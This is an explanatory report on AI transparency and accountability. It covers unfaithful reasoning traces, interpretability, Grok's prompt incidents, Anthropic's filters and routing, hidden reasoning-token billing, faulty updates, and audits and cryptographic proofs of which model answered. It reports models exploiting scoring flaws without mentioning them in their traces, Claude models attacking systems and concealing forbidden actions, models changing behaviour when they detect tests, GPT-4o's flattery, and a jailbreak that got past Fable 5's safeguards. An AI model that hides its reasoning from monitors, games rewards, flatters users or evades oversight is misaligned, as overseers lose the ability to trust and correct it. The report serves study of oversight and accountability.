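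Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

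*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. A user who sees only the answer, as users of proprietary models often do, would have seen no acknowledgment of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

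These traces mention the hint much more often than those of 2025, but the studies tested different models, so the difference does not establish that traces have improved. A trace that mentions the hint may also be inaccurate elsewhere.

Models can also give misleading reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that took plainly illogical steps to reach an answer and presented them as sound. When the researchers asked the models to check their own work in a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an error. The researchers took such results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms in the same set of 69 questions. This is weak evidence of awareness, because a model that objects to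 most of the answers it checks will catch nearly every real error.

The traces of the newest proprietary models are becoming less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes GPT-6 Astra's system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The models' design may further reduce what the traces contain. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other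 companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI still has good reasons to read reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final output. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A trace in which a model plans to deceive someone is strong grounds for an investigation, though finding nothing wrong in a trace is much weaker grounds for trust.

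### Interpretability in late 2026

The two best-known industrial teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's activations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems on which it could measure its progress.

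Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that his team once aimed mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team investigates why Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and develops monitors that read activations for misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words. It also tries to predict how training will change a model's behaviour. Anthropic also used such methods in its pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when it suppressed features linked to recognising a test to see whether the model would then behave worse.

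Anthropic researchers still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in the June edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026), but newer methods have a narrower target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures an activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. This could show an investigator concepts that are active in a model but absent from its reasoning trace. However, Gurnee and colleagues believe that most of a model's processing happens outside this set of concepts. In the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that more reliably finds the intermediate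 steps of a model's reasoning, and asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

The most optimistic researchers think the field was wrong about superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, argues that he and others misread the original evidence for it, which he helped to develop. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape found in both. He also retrained the model with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none in the original.

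In Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata counts each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study the neurons directly, without a second network that leaves some error unexplained.

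His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could distinguish with 95% accuracy between passages that activate the neuron and random text.

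The first result supports Cammarata's view that a neuron's strong activations account for most of its effect, although an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare behaviour. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from text about a topic such as Colorado. In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's output token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

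Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *MIT Technology Review* collected several responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. It is a central one, because a correct label for every neuron would not explain how millions of them together produce a piece of medical advice. Goodfire also has a financial interest, since it has discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught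 Sam Altman's Eye*.

### Whether accountability needs a full explanation

Cammarata's case for an eventual full explanation rests partly on automation. If neurons are readable and AI agents can run the experiments, much of the remaining work is routine, and there is far more capacity to do it than when people drew every graph by hand. Lindsey and colleagues found reasons for doubt in their own results. Their most consistent finding was that a model's mechanisms are very complex, even for simple prompts, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph, which nobody could take in, could describe them faithfully. The weights already describe completely what the model computes, but people can't use them as an explanation. Any usable explanation has to leave out most of the computation, and its value depends on whether the missing part is relevant to the question.

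Many questions about accountability can be answered with very little understanding of how a model works internally. A court can find that a company ignored a warning from its own testers without knowing what any neuron in the model does. Regulators have long approved medicines based on trials, even when scientists were unsure how the drugs worked, and they require manufacturers to report side effects after approval. The law also holds people responsible for their actions even though they, like AI models, give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning.

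Unlike a medicine in a trial, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour accordingly. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a medicine, though some knowledge of the model's internals could partly compensate.

How much explanation is enough depends on the claim being checked. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, a rejected applicant may suspect that her postcode counted against her. An outsider with black-box access can test this by running the application many times with different postcodes and everything else unchanged, provided that the same model, with the same instructions, answers every time. If the rejection rate changes, the postcode matters, and the investigator doesn't need to trace how. A developer that promises its model has no hidden dangerous tendency is making a far larger claim, because it has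 to rule out every mechanism that could produce one. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their methods found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence of safety, since there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem. No current method can support the developer's promise, so a regulator who accepts it is relying on the developer's word.

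## How hidden instructions, routing and updates change what users get

The postcode test of a bank's model works only if the model and its instructions stay the same. Customers of a commercial service can rarely be sure they do, because the provider can change either without telling them. The serving layer has six main parts.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | What the user usually learns |
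|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider's instructions and the user's message | One combined text for the model to work from | Nothing, unless the provider publishes the prompt |
| Filters | The message, attached files, web pages and the draft reply | The same text, or a block | That a block occurred, and sometimes the topic |
| Routing | The request | A choice of model | Sometimes the model's name |
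| Web retrieval | Search terms that the model writes | Pages and posts, which join the prompt | A list of sources, sometimes the search terms |
| Reasoning | The full prompt | A reasoning trace and an answer | The answer, sometimes with a summary or a token count |
| Updates | New weights, instructions or software | Different answers to the same questions | A release note, or nothing |

The failures of xAI's chatbot Grok are unusually well documented because Grok replies to people in public on the social network X.

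### System prompts

A provider can edit a system prompt in minutes and change the answers of every user at once. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the claims were unrelated to their questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

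xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It promised that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online, and it also introduced safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

Publishing Grok's prompt would probably not have been enough to prevent the May edit. An employee who could get around the company's rules might have changed the live prompt without updating the public copy, and outsiders can't confirm that the two match. Publication would help more against a subtler edit. If the instruction had slanted only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, few users would have suspected anything, but someone comparing versions of the published prompt might have noticed the change.

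*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompts telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The prompts were already public, so anyone could have read the new line beforehand, but it mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler, and a reader could hardly have predicted the posts from it.

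xAI's own account put the blame elsewhere. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to other code had inserted a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said the change also made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones. The company removed the code and published a new system prompt. If its account is right, the published prompt was not everything the model received, and people who checked it would have missed the instructions that mattered most.

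Elon Musk, who owns xAI, offered two other explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative (2025). All three explanations could be true, since an instruction can bring out what a model learned in training. But deleting old instructions would not fix a fault in the weights. Outsiders could not tell how much each cause contributed, because they could not run the same model with and without the instructions.

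### Filters

xAI's first remedy in July was a filter. While it was still deleting posts, the company said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Such a filter can stop a reply without changing the model's tendency to write it.

Anthropic has described its filters in more detail. Its Claude Fable models run with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the main model reads, including files, web results and memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

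Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Before restoring it on 1 July, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could therefore get Fable's help with a question in early June but not with the same question in July.

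Users see a notice when this happens, but they can't see how cautiously Anthropic has set the classifier. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those that trigger the biology classifier, so a biologist with a legitimate question can end up paying for no answer. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false alarms are rarest in the categories it charges for.

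### Routing

A provider can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 launched with this arrangement for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation (training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities). Under Anthropic's current rules, Claude Opus 5 handles blocked requests about biology, chemistry and some work on developing advanced AI, while the older Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive hacking. Anthropic's apps display a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

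Businesses that use the API get a refusal by default and must turn on rerouting themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each response then names the model that produced it. Once a conversation has been rerouted, later requests can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, even if they would not have triggered the classifier. A hospital can record all this, but patients who use its chatbot will learn of the switch only if the hospital tells them.

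Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests without telling users. The 319-page system card for Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, disclosed that this would apply to requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, rather than pass them to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's list of three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

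Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that leaving the ban unenforced would help those most willing to break it. Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised the day after the launch. It kept the restriction but made it visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 and the API returning a reason for each refusal. It also defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

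A researcher measuring Fable's skill at chip design would have recorded the weakened result as the model's true ability. A customer who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had interfered. Tests to identify which model answered might not have helped, because the answer would still have come from Fable. Still, there is a case for secrecy, since a determined user who sees a refusal knows to try different wording. Critics learned of the policy from the system card, and Anthropic reversed it before anyone could find out whether users would notice it on their own.

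### Web searches and Musk's opinions

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes the search terms, and software fetches the results and adds them to the prompt. The search terms can therefore shape the answer as much as an instruction would. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

The software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations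 in one of Grok's answers on the conflict concerned Musk. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text it gave him included an instruction to use sources representing all sides of a controversy, but did not mention Musk. His best guess was that Grok often looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question also affected the response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the two sides, although he had asked for a single word. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

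xAI confirmed much of this on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the published prompt that required independent analysis, and said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder.

Outsiders discovered the searches for Musk's posts because xAI let users see Grok's search terms and much of its reasoning. The final answer alone, "Israel", would have given them no reason to suspect such a search. A copy of the prompt helped them rule out the simplest explanation, that Grok had been instructed to look for Musk's posts. Since the prompt contained no such instruction, publishing it could not have prevented the searches.

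### Hidden reasoning and the bill

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the API returns the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic also offers summaries. It blocks requests for its Fable model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer, but still charges for them.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, accept that companies have good reasons to hide the traces. The text is long and messy, rivals could use it to copy the model, and attackers could use it to get around safeguards. But customers still pay for it. In the guide's example, a reply uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 and sees only 162. Sun and colleagues found a much higher share of hidden text in 2025, with about 25 reasoning tokens per answer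 token for OpenAI's o3 and about 46 for its o3-mini.

Suppose Claude Fable 5 writes a 400-token answer after a 10,000-token trace. At its launch price of $50 per million output tokens, the answer costs 2 cents and the trace 50 cents. If Anthropic reported 15,000 tokens for the trace, the customer would pay 77 cents instead of 52 and see the same answer.

The customer cannot catch such an error by counting tokens. The summary cannot be used to check the count, since Anthropic warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. Running the question again does not help, because a model can reason at different lengths each time. Even the full trace would not establish the exact count, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

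*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes that auditors check whether the count of hidden reasoning tokens is plausible by estimating it from only the question and the answer. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, the predictions came within 25% of the true length in only about 20% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject.

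*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three proposed auditing methods and found that all of them relied on evidence the provider supplied or could influence. An auditor could therefore check only whether the provider's reports were consistent. The paper shows what a dishonest company could do, but it gives no evidence that any company overcharges. It recommends evidence outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again.

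Another proposal, in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), is to charge by the character, which removes the incentive to divide a text into more tokens than necessary. Customers could then check the price of an answer they can read, but they still could not count the characters in a hidden trace.

The provider also influences how long the trace is. *What Is Reasoning*, a software developer's essay from August 2026, explains that a line in the system prompt sets the reasoning effort in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. API customers can choose this setting, but many leave it at the provider's default. If the provider changes the default, both the bill and the quality of the answers can change.

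### Updates and faults

People have complained that chatbots were getting worse almost since companies began selling them, but for a long time they had little more than anecdotes. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

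Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even when the code was correct.

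Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the mixed set, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51%. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, so the March version did better than guessing, but the original figures had greatly exaggerated the decline. A change in behaviour can cause problems for a business even if the model is no less capable. Software that expected plain code from GPT-4, for example, could stop working when the formatting marks appeared.

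OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour more than its abilities. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

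The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day. Within a week, a user could have talked to the old model, the new one, and the new one with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

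OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that it had explained too little in its release notes and promised to announce even small updates in future. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it could also withdraw the faulty version from all users in about a day.

Answers can also get worse when nobody intends to change the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults:

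- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made unlikely tokens too probable. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors.
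- Also on 25 August, new code triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some people had repeated problems while others had none. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot check this, and a deliberate reduction could look much the same to them as these faults did.

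Similar complaints about Claude Code followed in early 2026, and Anthropic again identified three causes. It had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, a bug had deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new system prompt line meant to shorten answers had made the code worse. Anthropic used that line from 16 to 20 April. Its tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes, and its staff were using different versions of the tool from the public, according to InfoQ (2026).

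Stella Laurenzo, a customer, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, though the account does not verify all her claims. Most customers have much weaker evidence, and someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week would struggle to tell a faulty update from a one-off bad answer.

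## How outsiders can check which model is answering

After an outside evaluator tests a model, the provider may serve a different one under the same name. Good answers do not rule this out, because a smaller, cheaper model can handle most everyday questions well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A substitution can invalidate published test results even if the provider means no harm.

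Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two further cases: a routing service that swaps in a cheaper model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the replies. Sizov (2026) points out in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that a company could also use a more expensive model than the one it names, to inflate its test scores. A software firm might also claim that a leading cybersecurity model had checked its code, and its clients could not confirm this.

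Outsiders can, without the provider's help, compare large numbers of answers to look for signs that another model has been substituted. The provider can offer stronger evidence by attaching a cryptographic proof to its answers or by running the model on secure hardware.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Many answers to the same prompt show how often the model uses each wording. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) bases a statistical test on these frequencies. An auditor collects answers to a set of prompts from the API and from a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

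The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)]

Here r and r′ are two answers to the same prompt from the reference, and a and a′ are two from the API. The function k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the expected score, which the auditor estimates by averaging over all collected pairs. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a version of k that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the API and the reference behave identically, all three expected scores are equal and the MMD is zero.

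Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a colour, so that k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The auditor collects ten answers from each source. The reference answers "red" eight times and "blue" twice, and the API gives each answer five times. The auditor counts matches, taking each pair within a source in both orders:

- Within the reference, 58 of 90 pairs match.
- Within the API's answers, 40 of 90 pairs match.
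- Between the two sources, 50 of 100 pairs match.

The estimated MMD is 58/90 + 40/90 − 2 × 50/100 = 0.089. To find out whether that is large, the auditor randomly splits all 20 answers into two groups of ten, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this thousands of times. About 35% of the splits will give a value at least as high, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one split in 10,000 would do so, and the auditor could conclude that the sources differ.

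Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They compressed some models by storing the weights with fewer digits, and gave others a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of trials. It nearly always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but it distinguished the small Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in only about 75% of trials. This weakness matters because a provider trying to cut costs is quite likely to substitute a smaller model from the same family.

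In summer 2024, the team audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper prints sample continuations of a paragraph about a book. All three from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year, while the three from Meta's weights varied. A reader who saw only one of Perplexity's samples would have had no reason to be suspicious. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says no provider saw the results before publication.

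A failed test does not show why the answers differ. The provider may have substituted another model, compressed the correct one, or made a mistake in the software that picks the tokens. When Gao and colleagues ran their audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that could change the answers. Answers that differ are not necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

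### No reference copy for proprietary models

The Llama audit was possible because Meta had published the weights. Auditors have no such independent reference for GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders can still check resellers against the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. At one, answers sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's own on difficult mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

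An auditor checking OpenAI itself has to compare its current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues proposed this method to detect whether an API has changed. It would have given customers better evidence than anecdotes during the faults at Anthropic in 2025, if they had saved enough answers beforehand. But a company that had served the wrong model from the first day would pass, since its answers would stay the same. An evaluator who tested a model before release could keep those answers and compare them with the public service's, although a new system prompt or filter could look much like a new model.

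Even for open-weight models, legitimate changes in how a provider runs a model make it harder to identify. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own randomness settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. In its method, the auditor runs the advertised model on their own machine and calculates how probable each token of the API's answer was under that model. An answer from another model tends to contain tokens that the advertised model would rarely produce. The method requires the model's weights, so it works for an open model such as Qwen but not for Claude or GPT.

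*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit mistakes an honest change for a substitution. The audit flagged a substitution in 78% of trials when the researchers replaced the model, and in 8% when they slightly changed the original model's randomness setting. But it also flagged one in 61% of trials when they kept the model and switched its reasoning effort between minimum and high. A customer using such an audit could have mistaken Anthropic's change to the default effort in Claude Code for a change of model.

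A dishonest provider can make detection even harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* analyses providers that recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model, and providers that randomly mix answers from two models. Mixing is hard to detect because the MMD is a squared distance, so if the provider substitutes a share s of the answers, the MMD falls to s² times its value for a complete substitution. In the colour example, with a reference that says "red" 80% of the time and a substitute that says it 50% of the time, the true MMD is 0.18 for a complete substitution and only 0.0018 for a 10% substitution. The auditor would need far more answers to distinguish the smaller value from chance.

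Most customers also cannot design an audit as freely as these researchers did, because they have a fixed interface and often want to check an answer they already have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore tries to identify a model from summaries of its reasoning alone. This suits commercial services, which hide the full reasoning trace, but the auditor still has to rely on text that the provider supplies.

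### Proving which weights produced an answer

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for what it calls provable inference. With each reply, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced it. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a short fingerprint that matches only one exact set of weights.
2. **Answer.** The model replies to a request in the usual way.
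3. **Prove.** The provider's computer generates a proof that the committed weights produced those tokens. It can do this after sending the reply.
4. **Verify.** The user runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof. It needs neither the weights nor a specialised AI chip.

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could prove which model produced an answer by using a zkSNARK, a type of proof that takes much less time to check than repeating the original calculation. The proof reveals nothing about the model's weights, so the company could keep them secret.

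Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the system starts from an interactive oracle proof and uses hash functions to turn it into a cryptographic proof. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover writes an encoded record of the whole calculation, and the verifier reads it at a few random places. The encoding spreads any error over much of the record, so reading a few places is very likely to reveal a false step. With the hash functions, the prover and verifier no longer need to exchange messages back and forth. The functions fix the record before determining which places the verifier reads, so the prover cannot tailor the record to those places.

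Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The prover's work depends mainly on the 17 billion. On one Nvidia H100 chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together, and the batch took nearly four minutes. With a single request, it proved about 17 tokens a second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

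Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the time and storage that the other steps require. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, which is a few kilobytes of text, is 18.78 megabytes. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread. A hospital could easily check a few answers a day this way, but a patient probably wouldn't want to wait 17 seconds to check every message.

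To produce the proofs, FlashProve used 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The average was about 72 times as much, rising to 94 at the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens of context, or roughly 750 English words, compared with about a million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, has announced a competing system with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its speed measurements alpha results. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting on verification, describes rapid progress over the past two years and says real-time proofs for the largest models are increasingly plausible.

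Any proof of this kind can leave a loophole in decoding. The weights produce only a probability for each possible next token, and decoding is the separate step that picks one, usually with a random number. If the proof covered the weights but let the provider choose the random numbers, the provider could generate twenty answers, all from the right model, and send the one it liked best. To prevent this, the provider has to fix the decoding settings and the source of the random numbers in advance, and the proof has to cover both.

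FlashProve itself could also contain errors. Claude helped write it, and people may find Claude's choices hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the program that runs, so people still have to compare them. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress", and according to Sizov, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

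Even a flawless proof would establish only that an answer came from the weights identified by a fingerprint. To find out whether customers get the model she tested, an evaluator has to collect proofs during her tests and check that customers see the same fingerprint. Hidden instructions could also change the answers without changing the weights. For example, a proof of the weights would not have exposed the prompt edit that set off Grok's claims about South Africa unless it also covered the complete prompt. Nor does a valid proof show that a model is accurate or safe.

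### Secure hardware and repeated runs

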